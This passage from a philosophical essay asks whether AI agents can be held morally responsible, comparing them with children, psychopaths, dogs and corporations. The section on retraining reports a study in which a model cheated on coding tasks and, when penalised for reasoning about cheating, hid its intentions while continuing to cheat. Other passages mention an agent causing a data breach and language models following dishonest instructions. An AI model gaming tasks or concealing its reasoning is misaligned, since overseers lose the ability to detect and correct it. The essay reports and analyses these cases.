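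This is sensible for an agent without an owner, but arresting a ship works because the ship is valuable and unique. Software can run in many copies, and seizing one may cause nobody any loss. The scheme therefore depends on the agent holding money, which Lima's participants were reluctant to allow. It also helps little in cases like Medicare, where the owner is easy to find.

Leibo and colleagues think the question of what an AI system "really" is matters only if the answer makes a practical difference. But the answer affects whether resentment is fair and whether shutting an agent down wrongs it. We can use their bundle of duties to decide whom to sue without settling questions of basic desert or quality of will, just as a court can seize a ship without finding it guilty.

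Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do set conditions, which they take from John Rawls. For Rawls, a person needs two moral powers, a capacity for a sense of justice and a capacity to form and pursue a conception of the good. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither requires sentience. They deny that today's agents have these powers and expect that future ones will have them only if somebody deliberately builds them in. They tentatively suggest that, if that happens, we should count such systems as persons but work out afresh what natural and artificial persons owe each other, because the two would differ so much in how they continue to exist and why they cooperate.

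Fenoglio takes the opposite view. He argues that being accountable means holding a position in a practice where others can challenge what one says and withdraw one's entitlements, and where one bears the consequences. People assess the words that language models produce, but only people hold such positions, so only people are accountable. He thinks that more capable models would not change this and that no behaviour could show that a model holds such a position, though he leaves open whether future institutions could give it one.

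Fenoglio and Leibo agree more than they seem to, since both think that standing comes from the community and not from inside the machine. They disagree mainly about whether we should confer it. If standing does come from the community, Fenoglio's argument cannot show that conferring it on machines would be a mistake. To show that, he would need some fact about the machines themselves.

### What retraining and shutdown can do

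When an AI agent does wrong, its developers can retrain it, restrict it or withdraw it. Retraining has an advantage over blaming a person when the aim is to prevent a repetition, because one change can reach every copy of the model, whereas a reprimand improves only the person who receives it.

Retraining can also backfire, as punishment can with people. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that cheated on programming tasks and described the cheating in its written reasoning. When they penalised it for reasoning about cheating, it learned to leave out its intentions and often kept cheating. The Toyota workers who hid their mistakes were responding to similar incentives. Such concealment matters for responsibility as well as safety, because the written reasoning is the closest thing anyone has to an agent's account of itself.

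Retraining is also a poor substitute for moral address. Ben's sister gave him a reason and left him to decide how to respond, whereas developers who adjust a model's parameters give it nothing to respond to. An operator can also put the complaint in words, as Shambaugh did, and a model may take it into account for as long as it remembers the conversation.

Shutting down an AI agent punishes it only if it has something to lose, and a system without experience or lasting concerns does not. If a system does have experiences, shutting it down might harm it, and it would be wrong to do that merely to satisfy someone's anger when nobody can establish the system's guilt. People who are unsure about the inner life of AI agents therefore have little reason to punish them either way, though they may have excellent reasons to shut them down.

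Neither measure repairs anything. After the Medicare breach, the government closed the portal and moved the data. The people who owed Australians an explanation for the delay were at OpenAI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the Guardian reported that the company had used AI to help write its notification email.

### Who gains when the machine takes the blame

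In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot gave Jake Moffatt wrong information about fares for bereaved passengers. When Moffatt took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, it argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal called this a remarkable submission and ordered the airline to pay. Few companies have made the argument so boldly, but the phrase "a rogue AI agent", used in the Australian government's press release, makes it easier to forget who ran the agent, on what terms and with which safeguards switched off.

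Users may also gain from delegating to a machine. Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025) paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but only 12 to 16 per cent were honest when they could have a machine report for them and tell it how far to favour profit over accuracy. They could get a dishonest result without saying anything false. In the same research, language models carried out openly dishonest instructions more often than human assistants did.

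Australia's government seems to have seen the danger. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". A review recommended considering a new crime of "failure to prevent", for companies that develop a harmful model and do not take reasonable steps to stop the harm. The prosecution would have to prove what the company did and failed to do, but not what the agent understood. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) adds that the government plans a regulator that could impose significant penalties, and that OpenAI and Anthropic both said they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents.

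A law like this would keep the blame off the machine, but it might still blame only the company and not the people who run it. Bot Mutiny cites the Guardian's report that OpenAI will face no criminal penalty over the breach. It also quotes the AI researcher Toby Walsh, who wants the people in charge of such companies to be criminally liable because the companies are too rich for fines to hurt. Some of the Boeing families wanted prosecutors to pursue former officials for a similar reason.

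## What "sufficient" would have to mean: the cases compared

A court can fine a company, and a regulator could one day restrict an AI agent, without deciding what either understands. But whether it is fair to resent them depends on their capacities. The table marks six capacities that philosophers have proposed as conditions for responsibility. Autism and psychopathy have separate rows. The last column gives the verdict on accountability, the kind of responsibility that makes resentment fitting.

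| Case | Consciousness | Intentions | Grasp of moral reasons | Concern for others | Self-control | Uptake of blame | Accountable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-abiding robot | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partial | Partial | No |
| Adults under pressure | Present | Present | Present | Present | Partial | Present | Yes |
| Children of about nine | Present | Present | Partial | Present | Partial | Partial | For some things |
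| Autistic adults | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present | Yes |
| People with severe psychopathy | Present | Present | Disputed | Disputed | Partial | Absent | Disputed |
| Dogs | Present | Partial | Disputed | Partial | Partial | Disputed | Disputed |
| Corporations | Absent | Disputed | Disputed | Absent | Partial | Partial | Disputed |
| AI agents | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Partial | Partial | Disputed |

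The verdicts follow the grasp of moral reasons most closely. Consciousness is a poor guide, since dogs have it and companies do not, and people disagree about both. Self-control is partial in almost every case, so it distinguishes few of them. But the verdicts follow the grasp of moral reasons partly because many of the arguments behind the last column use it as the test, as Wallace does. An attributionist, who looks only at the judgement an act expresses, would write "yes" for psychopathy and perhaps for corporations.

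Psychologists have some independent evidence about ordinary judgements. Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind* (2007) describes a study in which Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked people to rate the minds of 13 characters, including a five-year-old girl, a family dog, a sociable robot and God. The ratings fell along two dimensions: *agency*, which covered abilities such as planning and self-control, and *experience*, which covered feelings such as hunger and pain. Bower's *Two dimensions of mind perception* reports that participants thought characters high in agency deserved punishment for a misdeed, and most wanted to avoid harming those high in experience. They gave God a great deal of agency but little experience. Gray and Wegner's *Moral Typecasting* (2009) adds that people hold an adult responsible more often than a child, and see the child as more vulnerable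 to harm.

So people do not seem to think that a capacity for feeling makes someone punishable. However, agency's link with punishment is less surprising because morality was one of the abilities grouped under agency.

### Enough for what?

*Moral Agency* (Nailer 2022) lists six things that "blame" can mean: a private judgement that someone is bad, an emotion such as indignation, a look that expresses the emotion, a remark, social censure, or punishment. A reason for one of these need not be a reason for the next. Someone might rightly be indignant about a broken promise and still think that punishing it would be absurd.

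Criticism requires the least, since an act only has to express something about the agent. We can call Carl callous for exploiting his grieving colleague, or call Boeing reckless, without settling whether either could have taken moral reasons to heart. Calling the care robot unreliable isn't this kind of criticism, because we say the same about thermometers.

Demanding reasons from an agent makes sense only if it can weigh reasons and give them. This rules out dogs and toddlers. Companies can answer through their staff. AI agents can answer fluently, but their answers are a poor guide to why they acted. Zimmerman points out that we rarely call on people to answer for their good deeds, although they are as responsible for these as for their bad ones. Responsibility must therefore involve more than being open to such demands.

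Resentment requires more than anger does. In *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, Brink and Nelkin (2013) give the example of a very young child who carelessly damages a treasured keepsake. The owner might be angry for a moment, but resentment would be out of place because it presupposes that the child has wronged the owner. Brink and Nelkin also consider a man who injures someone out of malice, but whose serious mental illness gave him no real chance to do otherwise. They think the victim may still have hard feelings about the malice, but not resentment.

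How much agency punishment requires depends on its purpose. If the purpose is to give wrongdoers what they deserve, punishment requires at least as much agency as resentment does. If the purpose is only to deter or to protect the public, punishment need not require any blameworthiness, and Nailer repeats the old objection that it could then justify punishing the innocent. Brink and Nelkin add that moral and criminal responsibility involve different norms. Someone might be able to recognise that the law forbids robbery but not that robbery is wrong. They suspect that severe psychopathy impairs the ability to respond to reasons without removing it, and that it is a better moral excuse than a legal one, a view closer to Shoemaker's than to Finlay's.

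Agents do not all come to merit these responses in the same order. Ben may deserve his sister's resentment for reading out her diary even though he cannot yet give a decent account of why he did it. An AI agent can give a decent account of its actions, at length, and may still deserve no resentment.

### Thresholds and degrees

Brink and Nelkin think that blame and punishment are fair only if the wrongdoer had a *fair opportunity to avoid wrongdoing*. This has two parts:

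- **Normative competence:** the agent can recognise that an act is wrong (the cognitive part) and can act on that knowledge (the volitional part).
- **Situational control:** nothing outside the agent, such as a serious threat, takes away a fair chance to use that competence.

A person who lacks competence has an excuse such as insanity, while a competent person who drives a getaway car because a gang has threatened his daughter has the excuse of duress. Brink and Nelkin think philosophers have neglected situational control, which criminal lawyers have long recognised. Milgram's volunteers had only a weak excuse of this kind, because the experimenter never threatened them.

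Like Fischer and Ravizza, Brink and Nelkin want a standard of responsiveness to reasons that falls between always responding and responding once. They require the agent to respond *regularly*, and admit that this is vague. But they reject Fischer and Ravizza's view that anyone who can act on a reason in one case can do so in any. If that were true of acting on reasons, they reply, it should also be true of recognising them, yet Fischer and Ravizza require a regular pattern of recognition. Brink and Nelkin would excuse Mele's agoraphobic man, at least in part.

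The cases also suggest that the two parts may interact. Less competence may be enough for blame in an unprovoked murder, which is plainly wrong, than in a less clear case. The same peer pressure may excuse a teenager more than an adult. If so, no single level of competence is sufficient for responsibility in every situation.

Suppose psychologists could measure how well people recognise and act on moral reasons while their friends are egging them on. The scale runs from 0, for no ability, to 100, for a competent adult. Amina, who is sixteen and dropped a stone from a footbridge, scores 52. Her friend Callum, who dropped one too, scores 48. A competent adult would get 100 hours of community service for the same act.

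| Rule | Amina (52) | Callum (48) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold: full penalty from 50 up, none below | 100 hours | 0 hours |
| Graded: penalty in proportion to the score | 52 hours | 48 hours |
| Three verdicts: none below 30, half from 30 to 70, full above 70 | 50 hours | 50 hours |

Under the threshold rule, a four-point gap decides which of the two is blamed, and Amina is treated exactly like an adult who scores 100. If the test could be wrong by five points either way, their outcomes might easily have been reversed. Under the graded rule, the same error would make a difference of only five hours to either of them.

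But the graded rule gives five hours to a toddler who scores 5, although she could not understand what the hours were for. A sensible rule would therefore have a minimum, below which nobody is to blame, and degrees above it. Brink and Nelkin propose a rough version of this for criminal trials, in which juries could find a defendant guilty, not guilty, or guilty but only partially responsible. American courts mostly leave partial responsibility to sentencing, where judges may ignore it, or cannot act on it because the law fixes a minimum sentence. With a third verdict, someone would still have to decide where "partially" begins, but each mistake would matter less.

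The scale is also misleading because it gives each person a single number. Amina would score much higher when deciding about her knee than on the bridge. Simoneau-Gilbert's point about the pig applies here too. The minimum could also vary with the response, as it does in the everyday sense of "sufficient". On the invented scale, 20 might be enough for a telling-off and 80 for prison.

### What Kaiserman measures

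Kaiserman (2023), in *Moore on Degrees of Responsibility*, agrees that responsibility comes in degrees and describes how slowly the law accepted this. In the seventeenth century, the English jurist Matthew Hale recognised that people could be partly insane but did not think this excused them. His Scottish contemporary George Mackenzie argued that if complete madness removes punishment, partial madness should reduce it in proportion. From 1867, Scottish juries could reduce murder to culpable homicide on such grounds. England introduced a similar defence in 1957 and still allows it only for murder.

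Kaiserman rejects measuring responsibility by what the agent could have done. In his example, Alan breaks his diet and eats a slice of cake for ordinary reasons. Alan has a compulsive disorder that played no part in this, but it would have made him eat the cake even if he had badly wanted to refuse. So he could not have refused, yet he seems just as responsible as someone without the disorder. The example has the same structure as Frankfurt's case, with the disorder in place of Black.

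On Kaiserman's *contribution account*, responsibility depends on what actually caused the act. People are fully responsible if they acted entirely because of reasons to do it and the absence of reasons not to. If other things helped to cause the act, they are only partly responsible. The absence of reasons not to act distinguishes Alan, who ate the cake partly because nobody had poisoned it, from Betty, who cannot connect her appetite with her other reasons and would have eaten it even if it had been poisoned. The account also covers praise. A child who refuses one marshmallow now to get two later deserves only part of the credit if she would have given in had the marshmallow been a more tempting colour.

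This explains Alan well, but it gives surprising results in harder cases. If Amina dropped the stone to make her friends laugh, she acted for a reason, so she might be fully responsible however bad she is at resisting them. Kaiserman thinks the most plausible version of his account counts reasons relative to the agent's own values, so that someone radically mistaken about morality can still be fully responsible. That would include JoJo and Carl, and perhaps a dog that steals a sausage because it is hungry and nobody is watching. The account therefore seems better for measuring how far an act was the agent's own than for identifying whom we may blame. One could use Brink and Nelkin's conditions to decide who is open to blame, and Kaiserman's account to decide how much of a particular act to attribute to them.

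### What justifies blame

Brink and Nelkin think that blame usually involves some sanction, if only a reproach, and that people deserve a sanction only for what they had a fair chance to avoid. They compare this with the rule against retroactive laws, since it is unfair to punish people for breaking a law that nobody had announced. It is also unfair to punish people who did everything in their power to obey. By this standard we may blame most adults, including autistic people, and may blame children more as they grow. The standard excludes small children and animals. Brink and Nelkin say that they act on their strongest desires, or at best work out how to get what they want, but cannot ask whether they should want it.

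Arpaly's justification rests on good and ill will and does not mention fair opportunity. As Nailer explains it, someone who gives to charity only to reduce a tax bill deserves no praise, even in a world where greed reliably led to good results. This counts against Gogoshin's robot, whose only merit is reliability. People deserve blame if they act from ill will, doing wrong for the very reason that makes it wrong, or if they show too little good will. A husband who enjoys upsetting his wife shows ill will, and one who upsets her because he never considers her feelings shows too little good will.

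Nailer argues that a *basic* moral agent, the least demanding kind, must at least be able to have desires about what goes on in other minds, because other people's welfare, autonomy and fair treatment all involve their mental states. He imagines a thermostat that keeps an egg warm enough to hatch. It can register the chick's temperature but not its welfare, so it is not a moral agent. The same seems true of a care robot that checks wristbands but cannot represent a resident's pain.

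Nailer tentatively concludes that children become basic moral agents at around 18 months, and that some members of a few other species may be basic moral agents too. He relies on signs such as pretend play and recognising oneself in a mirror. Dogs usually fail the mirror test, so they probably do not qualify. *Flexible* moral agents can also use moral reasons to guide and justify what they do, and he thinks that only humans can do this, from about the age of three and a half. Arpaly thinks moral agency begins at roughly the age when children use "it's not fair" correctly.

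Nailer designed the basic standard to be as inclusive as possible, and by "blame" he means only judging an agent to be bad. Meeting the standard is therefore not enough for resentment or punishment. Even so, it may not include everyone he wants. Nailer regards psychopaths as bad people whom a theory should not exempt. The standard includes the cruel ones, who want their victims to suffer, but Carl only wants £500. On this account, a merely indifferent person is to blame if he is *capable* of good will and fails to show it, and philosophers dispute whether Carl is capable of it. Carl does have a desire about another person's mind, since he wants Ines to trust him. But he wants her trust only as a means to the money, and Nailer judges people's will by what they want for its own sake.

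A third justification is the good that blame does. Schlick, Vargas and McGeer all use some version of it. Behdadi and Munthe note that it would allow people to hold machines responsible without treating them as moral agents, and ask whether it would also lead us to hold infants and people with grave intellectual disabilities responsible whenever that was socially useful. This justification also lets off incorrigible wrongdoers, such as Robert Harris, whom many people most want to blame.

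| Case | Fairness and desert | Ill will, or too little good will | Good effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-abiding robot | No | No | Only if it learns from blame |
| Adults under pressure | Yes, but less if the pressure is severe | Yes | Yes |
| Children | By degrees | Yes, from an early age | Yes |
| Autistic adults | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People with severe psychopathy | In part | Yes if cruel, disputed if indifferent | Rarely |
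| Dogs | No | Probably not | Yes, as training |
| Corporations | Disputed | Disputed | Yes |
| AI agents | Disputed | Disputed | Little, if the developer is there to blame |

Different kinds of blame can have different justifications. Ill will seems enough for thinking badly of someone, because a private judgement imposes no penalty. Fairness matters once blame starts to hurt, so it is hard to do without when the penalty is prison. We can consider good effects when deciding whether and how to express blame that someone already deserves. On this division, correcting the robot might be worthwhile, but it would not be blame in either of the first two senses.

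### Responsibility outside a community

Gogoshin holds that anyone who is responsible is also a member of the moral community. Zimmerman thinks someone can be responsible without being a member. He sees the claim that there can be no responsibility without a moral community as in the spirit of Strawson and many later writers, and argues that no reading of it is both true and significant.

In one of Zimmerman's examples, Martha murders everyone else on Earth. Nobody is left who could appropriately resent her, but it would be grotesque to conclude that she had escaped responsibility. McKenna had discussed a similar case, in which Robinson Crusoe mercilessly beats his dog on a desert island. McKenna argues that Crusoe still carries the community of his earlier life in his head, and that we would have reason to blame him if we met him. Zimmerman replies that Crusoe's blameworthiness depends on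 something about Crusoe himself, not on his ever having lived in a community, since it is at least conceivable that someone could develop the necessary abilities alone.

This is convincing about what it takes to be blameworthy, but the community still matters because, as Zimmerman accepts, people normally need others to develop these abilities. Membership, unlike blameworthiness, also gives people standing to complain and others a reason to listen. The dog Molly has some of that standing, even if nobody can fairly blame her for anything.

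### Partial membership

If it is possible to have responsibility without membership, or membership without responsibility, then membership need not be all or nothing. It involves at least four things: being owed regard, being able to complain, being open to demands, and having a say in the rules. A newborn is owed regard. Molly is owed regard and can complain. A nine-year-old is owed regard, can complain, is open to demands, and perhaps has a little say in the rules. A company is open to demands and can complain through its lawyers, but few people think it is owed regard for its own sake.

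Brink and Nelkin's account fits this picture, since they treat an exemption as a broad and lasting excuse. An excuse's breadth and duration can vary independently. A phobia may last a lifetime but affect only a few choices, while brief confusion from dehydration may affect everything a person does that afternoon. Someone can therefore be excused in one part of life and remain a full member of the moral community in the rest, so Strawson's choice between engaging with people and managing them is too crude.

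Partial membership could also become a polite name for second-class status. *Responsibility and the Exclusion of Neurodivergent People* (2024) argues that Strawson's exemptions capture what seems like common sense to the average person in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, which is a particular cultural standpoint. The objection does not show that every exemption is a mistake, but it does mean that anyone who withholds part of membership should be able to name the missing ability, not just a diagnosis such as autism, and explain why that part requires it.

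### Wrongful inclusion and wrongful exclusion

Behdadi and Munthe propose replacing the question of whether artificial agents qualify as moral agents with the question of how, and how far, to include them in practices that normally assume moral agency. They think the existing debate has run together several different ideas of moral agency, and that its answers do not help anyone decide what to do. The answer to the new question would depend on how valuable the machine's work is, how much harm it might do, and how including it would affect people. They mention the possibility of treating simpler machines like dogs bred and trained for particular jobs, and more advanced ones like children, whose responsibility grows as they develop.

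They also face what they call a demarcation problem. There may be no rule that includes every human who belongs and still keeps all machines out. When in doubt, they would rather mistakenly treat something as a moral agent than exclude a real one.

The new question still depends on the old one. To predict what will happen if we include an AI agent, we need to know whether it takes in criticism or only produces an apology, and taking in criticism is one of the capacities in the first table. The advice to lean towards inclusion also assumes that wrongful inclusion does less harm than wrongful exclusion, which depends on who is being included and in what.

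Wrongful exclusion can do human beings serious harm. Shoemaker compares exemption with discrimination by race or sex, which keeps people out of something valuable for morally irrelevant reasons. If Ruth were exempted, her friends would stop telling her when she had hurt them. Wrongful inclusion can also do serious harm, above all when it leads to prison. So it seems reasonable to assume that a person can answer for what they did, to listen to their answer, and to require much better evidence before punishing them. If that assumption is mistaken in Ruth's case, it is easy to correct, because she can explain herself.

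The same policy makes less sense for machines. If Australia was wrong to treat the OpenAI agent behind the Medicare breach as beyond blame, it is hard to say what the agent lost, since its run had probably ended months earlier. Wrongly blaming the agent might have helped the company avoid answering for the breach. Harmed patients or passengers would then be left with a culprit that could neither pay them nor be sorry. Behdadi and Munthe's caution is more persuasive about whether machines can be *wronged*, because a mistake there could mean ignoring real suffering. For blame, the burden of proof should be on those who want to include the machine, at least while some person or company can answer for it. That burden would be harder to justify if AI agents came to have lasting interests of their own, because they would then lose something by being excluded.
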